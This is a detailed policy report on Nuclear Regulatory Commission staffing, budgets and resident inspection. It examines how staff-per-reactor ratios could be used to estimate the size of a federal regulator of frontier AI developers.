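# Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffing per reactor as a benchmark for AI oversight

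## What the NRC does and why its size is compared with AI oversight

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States agency that regulates civilian nuclear power and the civilian use of radioactive materials. Congress created it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its best-known job is to license and inspect the country's 94 commercial power reactors. Bloomberg Law's *Regulators Grapple With Meeting Nuclear’s ‘Now or Never’ Moment* (2023) reported that it had "nearly 3,000 employees" and a budget of nearly $1 billion a year. That is roughly thirty people per reactor, though the staff has shrunk since. Some people who want the government to oversee the companies building the most advanced artificial intelligence use this ratio to estimate how many officials the work would need.

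### The agency and its work

Before 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics in the 1960s charged that its rules on reactor safety, radiation and the siting of plants were too lax. By 1974, according to the NRC's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should handle the two duties. Congress abolished the commission and moved its weapons work and promotion of nuclear power to what is now the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the NRC, which opened on January 19, 1975. The NRC does not regulate military nuclear facilities.

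Up to five commissioners lead the agency. The President nominates them, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and the President picks one as chairman. The commissioners set policy, issue regulations and decide legal disputes, while an executive director runs the daily work from headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. The agency has four regional offices, in Pennsylvania, Georgia, Illinois and Texas. In June 2026 the NRC completed a reorganization that put reactor inspectors from headquarters and all four regions under one new office. The NRC's *Changes Ahead* presents this as a way to make inspection more consistent.

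The NRC's work begins with writing rules for how companies design, build, run and guard a plant. Congress gave it very wide discretion in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it set whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable in order to protect health and safety" (quoted in the NRC's *Governing Legislation*).

The NRC applies those rules to particular plants and people through licensing. A company needs a license to operate a reactor, and so does each person at the controls. A reactor's first license lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. To change the terms, for instance to run the reactor at higher power, a licensee must apply for an amendment and wait for the agency to review it.

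The NRC then inspects the plant to check that it complies with its license. Every plant gets a minimum set of inspections, called the baseline, however well it performs. Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees permanently based at the plant, share this work with visiting specialists. In fiscal 2024, inspection and assessment took about 5,960 hours per reactor. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC places each reactor in one of five performance categories, and reactors in worse categories get more inspection. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Reactors*, the response to poor performance can go as far as shutting a reactor down. The agency can also issue formal notices, fines and binding orders for significant violations.

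The NRC also pays for research. Its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research supplies technical expertise that does not come from the companies the NRC regulates, and looks for safety problems before they cause accidents.

Besides power reactors, the NRC licenses the plants that make and enrich uranium fuel, 29 research and test reactors (most of them at universities), the storage and transport of nuclear waste, and the dismantling of closed reactors. It also regulates radioactive materials in hospitals, factories and laboratories, although it has handed most of that work to the states. By the agency's count for 2024–2025, 39 states regulated more than 15,000 materials licenses under agreements with the NRC, which kept about 2,000. The NRC's total staff count therefore includes people who do not work on power reactors.

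### Who pays

Most of the NRC's money comes from the companies it regulates. In its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*, the NRC requests $892.3 million for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027) and expects fees to cover $756.2 million of it, about 85 percent. Federal law requires the agency to recover roughly its whole budget through fees, except for excluded activities such as international work and developing rules for new types of reactor.

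The NRC charges two kinds of fees. A company pays service fees for work on its own case, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. License holders as a group pay annual fees, which cover costs that don't arise from any single case, such as research and rulemaking.

Although the NRC collects fees from its licensees, Congress still appropriates its full budget every year, and the fee income reduces what the Treasury has to contribute. Elected politicians therefore determine how many staff the NRC can have, and that number may not reflect what safety requires.

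### Counting staff and counting plants

Federal budgets measure staffing in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time for a year. Two half-time employees make one FTE, and so do an engineer who leaves at the end of March and a successor who starts in April. Headcount is the number of people on the payroll on a given day, so it can differ from FTE when many people leave within a year.

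The NRC can also use fewer FTE than its budget provides for. The enacted fiscal 2026 budget provided for 2,802 FTE, while the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 projected that the agency would use about 2,453. News reports tend to count people. Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reported that Bradley Crowell, one of the commissioners, told senators the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. Those figures are for individuals, so subtracting them from a budget total in FTE would mix two units.

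The ratio's denominator is just as ambiguous, because it could count reactors, sites or companies. A site, or plant, holds one or more reactors, and an operating company runs one or more sites. The NRC counts 94 operating reactors at 54 sites under 21 parent companies. According to *Nuclear explained U.S. nuclear industry*, a page by the federal Energy Information Administration, 19 plants have one reactor, 31 have two, three have three, and one has four. Ownership is much more uneven. The NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units* shows Constellation as owner or operator of 21 reactors at 12 sites, while several other companies have a single reactor each.

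Dividing the same staff by companies instead of reactors makes the ratio about four and a half times as large. One reason to count reactors is that they are what can melt down. The NRC also counts about 80 different designs among the 94 reactors, so what an inspector learns at one applies only partly to the next. One reason to count companies is that a company's management decides how seriously its plants take safety. Inspectors are also stationed at sites rather than at individual reactors.

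### The comparison with AI

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them because, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), only a handful of companies can assemble the computing power, energy, capital and specialized expertise required. The paper adds that having few firms makes enforcement less expensive and lets officials review each one more promptly and thoroughly, but it warns that the number may grow. The policy proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) still refers to "a handful of powerful developers". On any plausible count, there are fewer of them than the 21 companies that run American reactors.

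Nuclear power interests people who think about AI oversight because its accidents are rare but a single one can be catastrophic. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. The paper's comparison is with power plants, not nuclear weapons, and it likens a reactor meltdown to a takeover by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such comparisons have become common enough that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys them. It finds that researchers are studying the NRC and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints for an AI regulator, and that those who do these case studies tend to recommend adapting the models they have studied. This is a reason for some caution, since people usually pick a case because they already expect it to be instructive.

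By the autumn of 2026, the comparison had moved beyond research papers. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposed a new federal agency, with the NRC as one of the reference points for its design. Sunstein favors a commission of about five members, independent of the President if the courts allow it, and leaves open whether AI companies might pay for it. A few weeks later, a former safety lead at OpenAI called for frontier model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", according to Chen (2026) in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies, an arrangement based partly on the one at nuclear plants.

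The NRC is one of several possible models for an AI regulator. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described how industry and the administration might converge on a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

None of this determines how many staff the proposed commission would have, and Sunstein's notes don't specify its size. A ratio from an existing regulator is a tempting way to estimate it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for a regulator that would approve frontier models, makes a similar comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's 2024 budget included $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products, work that covers around 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. *Certified Safe* concludes that a frontier AI regulator would hardly need a comparable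 budget because it would have far fewer things to oversee.

The result of such reasoning depends heavily on which agency one starts from. The FDA's $4.6 billion budget comes to about $115,000 per facility. The NRC's budget request for fiscal 2027 comes to about $9.4 million for each of the 95 reactors it expects to be operating, or about eighty times as much. Both figures are crude because each budget also pays for other things, but more careful accounting is unlikely to close a gap that large. Anyone who starts from the NRC has already assumed that an AI developer is more like a reactor than a drug factory.

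### The argument in four premises

Suppose an agency employs *S* staff to oversee *N* entities, and there are *M* frontier AI developers. The argument from the ratio concludes that overseeing the developers would take about *M* × *S*/*N* staff. To get there it needs four premises:

1. The NRC's size reflects what overseeing a dangerous facility requires.
2. More oversight staff buys more safety.
3. The need for staff grows with the number of regulated entities, and one AI developer counts as one such entity.
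4. Regulators could do comparable work at an AI developer.

The sections that follow test these in turn. It helps to be clear beforehand about what each one asserts.

The NRC's staffing results from a long series of decisions by Congress, presidents and commissioners. Premise 1 is that those decisions were based on what the work required. If they were mostly based on something else, such as public alarm after an accident or a later wish to cut costs, then the ratio reflects the politics of nuclear power and gives little guidance on what any other technology needs.

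Premise 2 gives the reason for wanting the staff. Someone could accept that a regulator of a certain size is normal for a dangerous industry and still doubt that its last five hundred employees prevent any accidents. The premise needs evidence that safety improves when oversight staff are added and worsens when they are cut, which is hard to find in an industry where serious accidents are so rare.

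Premise 3 contains two claims. The first is that the staff a regulator needs grows in proportion to the number of entities it regulates. Some staff are variable in this way, but any regulator also needs fixed staff, since somebody has to write the rules even for a single reactor. The formula above treats all staff as variable, so with only a handful of developers to multiply by, a large fixed component would make its answer too low. The second claim is that an AI developer is the counterpart of a reactor. The usual ratio divides by reactors, but a developer is a company that may train many models and run them in many data centers. The nuclear figures don't establish whether the counterpart of a reactor is the company, the model or the data center.

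Premise 4 concerns the work itself. An NRC inspector can check a plant against its license, written requirements and decades of operating experience. For frontier AI, much of the relevant knowledge is still inside the companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators are therefore better placed to judge whether a developer's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for it. Judging practices would take different skills from a reactor inspector's, and perhaps a different number of staff.

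## Staff per reactor: which staff are counted and what they are divided by

For fiscal 2027, the NRC has asked Congress for 2,606 full-time equivalents (FTE) and expects to oversee 95 operating power reactors. That comes to 27.4 FTE per reactor, which overstates how many people oversee a reactor because more than a third of those FTE go to other work. The budget request breaks down the staff in enough detail to calculate a more accurate ratio.

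| Staff counted | FTE | FTE per reactor | Budget ($ million) | Budget per reactor ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,606 | 27.4 | 892.3 | 9.4 |
| Operating-reactors line with its share of corporate support | 1,622 | 17.1 | 555.2 | 5.8 |
| Operating-reactors line alone | 1,276 | 13.4 | 373.5 | 3.9 |
| Oversight within that line | 445 | 4.7 | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| Plant inspection under the Reactor Oversight Process | 280 | 2.9 | 65.1 | 0.7 |

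The staff in each row are a subset of the staff in the row above. The NRC currently counts 94 reactors, and the ninety-fifth is probably Palisades in Michigan, a closed plant that the agency cleared in July 2025 to run again. Adding or removing one reactor changes these ratios by about 1 percent, while they vary by a factor of nine depending on which staff are counted.

### What each count includes

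The whole-agency figure includes four groups outside the operating-reactors line. The NRC's request includes 306 FTE for new reactors, 419 for nuclear materials and waste, 542 for corporate support, and 63 for the Office of the Inspector General, which audits the agency and investigates misconduct.

The new-reactor staff mostly review designs and sites for unbuilt plants. In 2027 the NRC plans to assign 49 FTE to seven applications to build advanced reactors, or seven FTE per application, and another 15 to certifying one small reactor design. This work doesn't cover the 95 reactors already running, so a ratio for existing plants should exclude these staff. They might be worth counting in a benchmark for approving AI models before release, since their work is the closest thing at the NRC to that task.

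Only some of the materials and waste work is related to power reactors. The category includes 176 FTE for users of radioactive materials such as hospitals and factories, and 87 for dismantling closed facilities and for low-level waste. This work has little to do with running a reactor. Another 85 FTE deal with storing and transporting spent fuel and 71 with the plants that make fuel, work that is needed largely because of power reactors. Adding these last two groups, with their overhead, to the 1,622 FTE in the second row of the table would raise the ratio from 17.1 to about 19.2.

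The NRC's fee calculations offer a rough check on this. To work out what reactor owners should pay, the agency assigns $651.3 million of its 2027 budget to operating power reactors, which is 73 percent of the total, or $6.9 million per reactor. The $651.3 million is more than the $555.2 million in the table, so it must include some work from outside the operating-reactors line. If staff were distributed in the same proportion as money, operating reactors would account for about 1,900 FTE, or 20 per reactor. So 17 to 20 is a fair estimate of the staff per operating reactor, including overhead.

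The operating-reactors line covers the 95 power reactors and also 29 "non-power" facilities, mostly research reactors. The NRC budgets 30 FTE for licensing and overseeing the non-power facilities, including reviews of several new applications. Without those 30 FTE, the line comes to 13.1 FTE per power reactor instead of 13.4.

That correction is tiny, but the NRC devotes about one FTE to each non-power facility and thirteen to each power reactor, a difference that matters for the argument about AI. For users of radioactive materials, the agency has 176 FTE and about 2,000 licenses of its own, or about one person for every eleven licenses. The ratio is lower still without the staff who support and check the states' programs. Staffing ratios within this one agency therefore differ more than a hundredfold, depending on how much harm a licensee could do and how complicated its facility is. The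 kind of entity affects the NRC's need for staff at least as much as the number of entities, the factor named in Premise 3 of the argument.

Less than half of the staff time in the operating-reactors line goes to oversight in the sense of checking on plants. Licensing takes 303 FTE, or 3.2 per reactor, to handle requests from plants that already have a license. For 2027 the NRC forecasts 522 license amendments and exemptions, more than five per reactor, and 255 other licensing tasks. Supervisors and support staff within the line account for 283 FTE and research for 88. Event response, training, rulemaking, international work and a few smaller items make up the remaining 157.

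The ratio probably overstates how many people the NRC would need for one more reactor. Besides staff who review license amendments and do other work that grows with the number of reactors, it counts staff who would be needed however many reactors there were, such as those who write rules.

Of the 445 FTE for oversight, the NRC assigns 280 to inspecting plants and assessing their performance under the Reactor Oversight Process. The rest goes to other forms of oversight, probably including some of the agency's work on cybersecurity, emergency planning and "force-on-force" inspections, in which a mock attack tests a plant's guards. The figure of 2.9 FTE per reactor comes closest to most people's idea of inspectors at a plant. But it is an average of inspection effort that includes visiting specialists, so it doesn't mean that three people are stationed at each reactor.

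The inspection figure is comparable to the 5,960 hours per reactor that the NRC spent on inspection and assessment in fiscal 2024. A full-time year of 52 forty-hour weeks is 2,080 hours, so 5,960 hours equals 2.9 years of full-time work. The two figures match more closely than they should, because nobody spends every paid hour on inspection, so supplying those hours took more than 2.9 people, and the 2027 request assumes a leaner inspection program than the one in 2024. Still, the budget and the hours worked give figures of similar size.

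### Supervisors, support staff and contractors

Counting only inspectors understates the staff a new agency needs, because inspectors need managers, computers, offices and people to hire and pay them. At the NRC, much of this falls under corporate support, which includes information technology, recruitment, financial services, building security and similar functions. Corporate support accounts for 542 FTE, about one in five of the total.

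Appendix A of the NRC's request allocates 346 of these staff to operating reactors, 83 to new reactors, and 114 to materials and waste. (The sum is 543 because of rounding.) These shares closely match each program's share of direct staff, which suggests that the NRC adds about 27 corporate support staff for every 100 people working directly on a program. Adding the 346 staff raises the operating-reactors total from 1,276 to 1,622 FTE, or from 13.4 to 17.1 per reactor. Appendix A excludes the Inspector General's office from the allocation.

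The same method works for smaller groups. The operating-reactors line has 283 supervisors and support staff, and 993 people who do everything else. Inspection under the Reactor Oversight Process accounts for 280 of the 993, or 28 percent. If inspection is also assigned 28 percent of the supervisors and support staff and 28 percent of the corporate support, it comes to about 457 FTE, or 4.8 per reactor. The same calculation for all oversight gives 7.7 per reactor. These are estimates, since inspectors may need more or less supervision than licensing engineers do. By these estimates, an agency that wanted the NRC's level of inspection but budgeted only for the inspectors would have around 40 percent fewer staff than it needed.

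FTE counts also leave out contractors, while the NRC's dollar figures include contracts and travel as well as pay. Plant inspection costs about $233,000 per FTE, compared with $342,000 for the whole agency and $526,000 for corporate support. Salary differences are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. The more expensive programs buy more from outside, such as cloud computing and armed guards. This is why the budget per reactor shrinks faster than the staff per reactor down the first table. It also means two regulators with equal numbers of staff can differ a good deal in what they can do. An AI regulator that hired outside firms to test models would look small if one counted only its employees.

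### Dividing by sites and companies

The NRC budgets by program rather than by reactor, so its staff can also be divided by site or by parent company. The table below uses 54 sites, a total that the Energy Information Administration's figures confirm, and 21 parent companies. Including Palisades would add a site and might add a company. The extra site would lower staff per site by about 2 percent, and an extra company would lower staff per company by about 5 percent.

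| Staff counted | Per reactor (95) | Per site (54) | Per company (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 27.4 | 48.3 | 124.1 |
| Operating-reactors line with corporate support | 17.1 | 30.0 | 77.2 |
| Operating-reactors line alone | 13.4 | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| Oversight within that line | 4.7 | 8.2 | 21.2 |
| Plant inspection | 2.9 | 5.2 | 13.3 |

The largest figure in this table is 42 times the smallest, though all of them come from the same budget and any could be described as the number of NRC staff per regulated entity. Someone could therefore accurately cite 124 officials per company to argue for a large AI regulator, or three per reactor to argue for a small one.

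Dividing by site makes the most sense for inspection. Two reactors at one site usually share management, a security force and an emergency plan, so an inspector can check some things once for both. The average site has 1.8 reactors and gets a little over five FTE of inspection a year. For licensing, the reactor is often the better unit because each reactor has its own license with its own conditions.

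The company column needs the most care, although it looks like the natural one for AI because a frontier developer is a company. Its figures are high mainly because the average nuclear company owns between four and five reactors, and few real companies are close to that average. If every reactor took 17.1 FTE, Constellation's 21 reactors would take about 360 FTE and a single-reactor company would take 17, compared with the company average of 77. Applying the company figure to an AI developer implicitly assumes that the developer has the equivalent of four or five reactors.

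Whether an AI developer counts as one facility or several depends on how separate its models are. A developer with several frontier models in use and another in training arguably runs several hazardous facilities at once. But one could also argue that the models share so much code, staff and safety practice that the company is a single facility. This choice affects the estimate more than most of the budget details do.

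### How "about three thousand" went out of date

The round figure of three thousand staff comes from older budgets. The NRC's 2027 request is 18.2 percent below the FTE in its 2018 budget, which implies about 3,190 FTE in 2018. The NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* reports that the 2026 request is 17.8 percent below the 2017 level, which implies about 3,400 in 2017. The 2025 budget provided for 2,921. Three thousand was therefore a reasonable round number for both 2018 and 2025, and people kept using it.

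| Fiscal year | FTE in the budget | FTE used |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,929 | 2,784 |
| 2025 | 2,921 | 2,809 |
| 2026 | 2,802 | about 2,453 (projected) |
| 2027 | 2,606 (requested) | |

The text that the NRC proposes for the 2027 spending law contains dollar amounts but no number of staff. The FTE listed as "enacted" is the number of staff the money is meant to support, and it is the nearest thing the NRC has to an authorized staff level. It can differ from the number requested. For 2026, the NRC requested 2,792 FTE and the enacted budget provided for 2,802. Some of the jobs counted in either number may go unfilled.

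In 2024 and 2025, the NRC used 4 to 5 percent fewer FTE than its budget provided for, a small gap for an organization that is always replacing people. The projected gap for 2026 is 12 percent, but part of it may come from a difference in coverage. The budget total includes 68 FTE for the Inspector General's office. The projection comes from the NRC's quarterly status report, which doesn't list that office among the programs whose spending it tracks. If the projection also excludes the office, the budget figure to compare it with is 2,734 FTE and the gap is about 10 percent, still more than twice as large as in either of the previous two years.

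Even the figure for FTE used lags when an agency is shrinking, because it still includes the months that people worked before they left. According to the same status report, 357 people left the NRC and 72 joined between October 2025 and June 2026. The agency probably had fewer people at work in the summer than the figure of 2,453 suggests.

The NRC's main appropriation stays available until the agency spends it, so money budgeted for an unfilled position can carry over into later years. Including money carried over, the NRC had about $1,001 million available for fiscal year 2026. By June 30, three quarters of the way through the fiscal year, it had committed 65 percent of that amount and spent 52 percent. Dividing appropriations by the number of reactors can therefore overstate what the agency spends per reactor in that year.

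The NRC's 2027 request of 2,606 FTE is 7 percent below the enacted budget for 2026, and the agency presents it as a reduction. But it is about 6 percent more than the agency expects to have used in 2026, so the NRC would have to hire more people than it loses to reach it. With the staff projected for 2026, the whole-agency ratio is already down to 25.8 per reactor. Using 3,000 staff would give 31.6, more than a fifth too high.

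Congress has not yet enacted the NRC's budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. A temporary law continues spending at current levels, with a few exceptions, through December 11, according to *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms* (Gringlas, 2026). For the NRC, those levels come from the 2026 spending act, which President Trump signed on January 23 (House Appropriations Committee, *Advancing American Strength*, 2026). Unless one of the exceptions affects it, the agency is operating at a yearly rate of about $971 million, or $10.2 million per reactor, instead of the $9.4 million per reactor it requested.

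The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text of the 2027 energy and water bill, which funds the NRC, on November 12. At the end of November, Congress had not finished any of its twelve regular spending bills, and another temporary funding extension looked most likely, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the committee, expected an extension until February or March. The 2,606 FTE are therefore still the administration's proposal, and the final number could be higher or lower.

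### Choosing a version

The whole agency is the right count for measuring how large an institution the United States maintains to regulate civilian nuclear power, and there is little reason to divide it by anything. The count includes staff whose work covers hospitals, fuel plants and proposed reactors, so dividing it by the 95 operating reactors attributes all of that work to them.

The best general-purpose ratio is 17.1 FTE per reactor, which covers the full work of regulating an existing plant, including licensing, inspection, research and overhead. It comes from the NRC's own allocation, includes the support that inspectors need, and leaves out work on other kinds of facility apart from the 29 small ones. It is also the fairest starting point for a comparison with AI, provided that the AI regulator would do the same range of jobs. It would be too high for a body that only tested models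 or only inspected companies.

Inspection alone takes 2.9 FTE per reactor, or 5.2 per site. Supervisors and overhead raise the per-reactor figure to 4.8. People who propose placing examiners inside AI companies are describing this kind of work, so they should compare their numbers with these figures, not with 27.

Comparisons over time also depend on which staff are counted. Between the 2025 budget and the 2027 request, the whole agency shrinks by 11 percent. The operating-reactors line shrinks by 15 percent, from 1,498 to 1,276 FTE, while the new-reactors line grows by 4 percent. The number of operating reactors in the NRC's budgets stays at 95. The whole-agency ratio therefore understates the decline in staff for existing plants by about a quarter. For recent years, FTE worked is also a better measure than FTE budgeted where both exist, because unfilled positions provide no oversight. The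 budgeted number is still useful for showing how much oversight Congress was willing to pay for.

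## Resident inspectors: what a permanent presence at each plant provides

Every operating plant has at least two resident inspectors, but residents make up only about 40 percent of the staff the NRC budgets for inspecting plants. The rest, whom the residents depend on, are visiting specialists and colleagues who run the program and assess the results.

### How the program began

In the early 1970s, federal inspectors traveled to nuclear plants from five regional offices. According to *Is It Working* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors, they spent only about a quarter of their time on site and the rest preparing for visits and evaluating them afterwards. The NRC noted that inspectors had so little time to watch the work that they had to rely heavily on the companies' own records.

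A two-year trial began in June 1974, seven months before the NRC opened. Two inspectors moved close to the plants they inspected, and each covered two sites. The NRC concluded from the results that inspectors could use their time better this way, and in June 1977 the commissioners decided to station an inspector full time at every operating plant. The first 20 moved in the summer of 1978. The Three Mile Island accident happened less than a year later, and the NRC then extended the program to every site.

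The founders of the resident inspector program wanted inspectors who knew the condition of the plant, could check the company's claims independently and could respond quickly when something went wrong. William Travers, then the NRC's executive director, recounts this history in *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (1999). In 1980 Congress worried that one inspector might not know enough to oversee everything at a plant and might lose objectivity through daily contact with its employees. The NRC responded with qualification requirements, a limit on the length of postings, a stricter code of conduct and more contact with supervisors. It also set a minimum of two resident inspectors at every operating site.

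### How many residents a site gets

In 1988, concerned about safety performance, the NRC increased staffing under a policy known as N+1, which gave each site one more resident inspector than it had reactors, so a site with two reactors had three residents. At sites with more than one reactor, the NRC did not need the extra inspector for the minimum required inspections, so that inspector looked into problems specific to the plant, helped at other sites and covered for absent colleagues.

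By 1999 Travers wanted to end N+1 at the 34 sites with more than one reactor. Performance had improved a great deal, with automatic emergency shutdowns falling from an average of 5.28 per reactor in 1985 to 0.49 in 1998. Travers also argued that permanent posts put inspectors in the wrong places, because residents mostly inspect their own plant even when another needs more attention. The regional offices had shrunk their own staffs to absorb recent budget cuts, so they increasingly had to borrow residents from good plants to inspect weaker ones.

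Three of the five commissioners approved the change. A fourth, Edward McGaffigan, voted against it and preferred to wait for the results of a trial of the new Reactor Oversight Process, according to the NRC record of the votes. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the agency was removing about 20 percent of its on-site inspectors. That figure looks right, since one post at each of 34 sites is about a fifth of the roughly 170 posts under N+1.

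Travers kept the second resident at sites with a single reactor. One inspector cannot cover a plant during vacations, training and work elsewhere, and two can discuss a doubtful issue before raising it with the company.

The resulting policy still applies. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), the inspection manual chapter that governs this work, assigns two residents to sites with one or two reactors and three to sites with three reactors. Vogtle in Georgia, the only site with four, has its own staffing plan. Managers can approve exceptions and can add residents, for example where a site's reactors have different designs.

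The policy implies 109 residents at the 53 sites other than Vogtle. Vogtle probably brings the total to about 113, or 1.2 per reactor. In December 2022 the NRC put the number of residents at about 150, but that included people at fuel plants and at reactors under construction.

This policy is relevant to Premise 3, the claim that the need for staff grows with the number of regulated entities. The NRC assigns two residents to a site whether it has one reactor or two, and adds more only when there is a third.

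### What residents do

A federal regulation gives resident inspectors the same access to the plant as regular employees, as long as they follow the site's security and radiation rules. The company must give them free office space and may not tell its staff that an inspector has arrived.

On a typical day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch operators adjust equipment, and observe tests and repairs. They also walk through the plant to check its condition and ask workers whether they have safety concerns. Workers can bring them allegations in confidence. Much of what residents read is the company's own reports on its problems and how it plans to fix them. When something goes wrong, residents make the agency's first assessment on site. The NRC publishes their findings in quarterly reports, according to its *Resident Inspector Program*.

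The NRC's permanent presence at a plant is mostly limited to regular working hours. At sites with two or more residents, a resident or qualified substitute should be there during the regular working week, and the NRC manual says coverage should not lapse for more than three working days in a row. For nights, weekends and holidays, the NRC requires at least 50 hours of inspection per site per year, at unpredictable times. Those periods total more than 5,600 hours a year, so the required minimum covers less than 1 percent of them. Residents don't have to live within a set distance of the plant, but in an emergency the agency expects a representative on site within two to eight hours, according to the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025).

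Many residents come from the Navy's nuclear program or the nuclear industry, and others come straight from college. Most have degrees in engineering or science. Trainees work alongside experienced inspectors and take courses at the NRC's technical training center in Chattanooga, Tennessee. To qualify, they must satisfy a board of at least three examiners. Residents take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor at their plant.

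The NRC has not always had enough qualified people for these posts. In the 1990s it had more vacancies than graduates of its development program, and it often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, to finish qualifying on the job (NRC, 1997). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a recruit who trained on one of the two main American reactor types and was promptly posted to a plant of the other type. One anecdote doesn't show how common such mismatches were, but a site can have its full number of residents and still lack some of the expertise they are supposed to have.

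### Keeping residents independent

In 1998 the commissioners raised the limit on how long a resident may stay at one plant from five years to seven, citing "the realities of the budget situation" (NRC (1998)). From July 2026 the limit is ten years. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-028* (2026) records the same change for residents at fuel plants. Residents may apply for another site when their time is up, but they should normally spend at least four years elsewhere before returning to a former plant.

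A longer posting lets the inspector learn the plant's quirks and means fewer families have to move. But it also gives the inspector more time to adopt the staff's view of the plant's problems, which was one of the two things Congress worried about in 1980.

The conduct rules focus on ties that someone could check. Inspectors may not buy, rent or lease property from a plant's owner or its contractors, though they may buy a house from a plant employee at a fair price on the open market. They must consult their managers about friendships with plant employees, and about a spouse or child who works for the company. They should avoid company parties and picnics unless they attend in an official capacity. They may play on a local sports team with plant workers, eat in the plant cafeteria at the normal price, and join the same credit union as plant workers.

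NRC supervisors monitor whether resident inspectors remain objective. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company. Each resident spends at least a week a year inspecting another site. Managers talk to residents several times a week, observe each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and assess the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal.

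During site visits, managers also ask the company what it thinks of the inspection program. Companies need some way to complain about an unfair inspector, but an inspector who knows that managers will ask the plant for feedback has a reason to avoid conflict. These rules can do little about an inspector who follows them all but comes to trust a well-run company.

### How baseline inspection works

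Baseline inspections cover seven areas of safety, which the NRC calls cornerstones:

- preventing events that could start an accident
- keeping the systems that would respond to one in working order
- maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, such as fuel cladding and the containment building
- preparing for emergencies
- protecting workers from radiation
- protecting the public from radiation
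- guarding the plant against sabotage and intruders

Inspectors follow written procedures for each area that specify what to examine, how often, and how many examples to check. Under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2025), they carried out about 33 of these procedures a year at each plant. The fire protection procedure required 16 to 24 checks before the 2026 revision.

Inspectors see only a small sample of what happens at a plant. They use a mathematical model of how each plant could fail to pick the equipment and activities whose failure would add most to the risk of an accident. The reasoning is that a company that handles its most dangerous equipment properly probably has sound processes in general. This makes good use of limited time, but because the sample is not random, nobody can use it to calculate how often things go wrong across the plant. Inspectors are also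 less likely to look at a hazard that the risk models underestimate.

When inspectors find that the company has fallen short, they first decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, the NRC grades its effect on risk on a scale from green (very low significance) through white and yellow to red (the highest). The agency uses the same scale to grade performance data that companies report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A white, yellow or red result generally leads to additional inspection (NRC).

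Residents do most of the procedures for daily operations and maintenance. Specialists from the regional offices, who each know one subject well and have seen it at many plants, come for work that needs deeper expertise, mainly engineering, radiation protection, emergency planning, security and the testing of reactor operators. Before a visit, they ask the senior resident, who knows the plant well, what is happening there. They also brief the senior resident on their findings before presenting them to the plant's managers.

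Under the program in force until 2026, engineering inspections by visiting teams averaged 280 hours a year at each site. Each four-year cycle included one comprehensive inspection of 490 hours and three narrower ones of 210 hours each, for a total of 1,120 hours. The comprehensive inspection took a team of seven, later six.

Total baseline inspection hours have changed little for most of the program's life. When the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000, the baseline took about 2,165 hours per site per year, according to King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Before the 2026 revision it took 2,012 hours, 7 percent less. The second figure is nominal and applies to a site with two pressurized-water reactors, the more common American type. King's breakdown by subject adds up to slightly more, 2,018 hours.

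| Subject | Hours per site per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety (the first three areas) | 1,145 | 57% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 7% |
| Radiation protection (workers and public) | 115 | 6% |
| Security | 287 | 14% |
| Event follow-up, performance data and the company's handling of its own problems | 327 | 16% |
| Total | 2,018 | 100% |

Total hours have held steady, but NRC staff told the trade magazine POWER that hours for security had risen substantially since 2000 while hours for reactor safety had fallen.

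### From hours to people

The NRC's 2027 budget request includes 5.2 full-time equivalents of plant inspection per site, even though 2,012 hours looks like a job for one full-time employee, at 2,080 paid hours a year.

Part of the difference arises because the 2,012 hours cover only time spent carrying out inspection procedures. They exclude preparing for inspections and writing them up, as well as inspectors' travel, training and leave. They also exclude the time residents spend making daily rounds to track the plant's condition, answering allegations and attending meetings. Additional inspections at plants with problems and the work of staff who assess each plant's performance are not included either. All of this took 5,960 hours per reactor in fiscal 2024, or about 10,400 per site, which is five times the nominal baseline.

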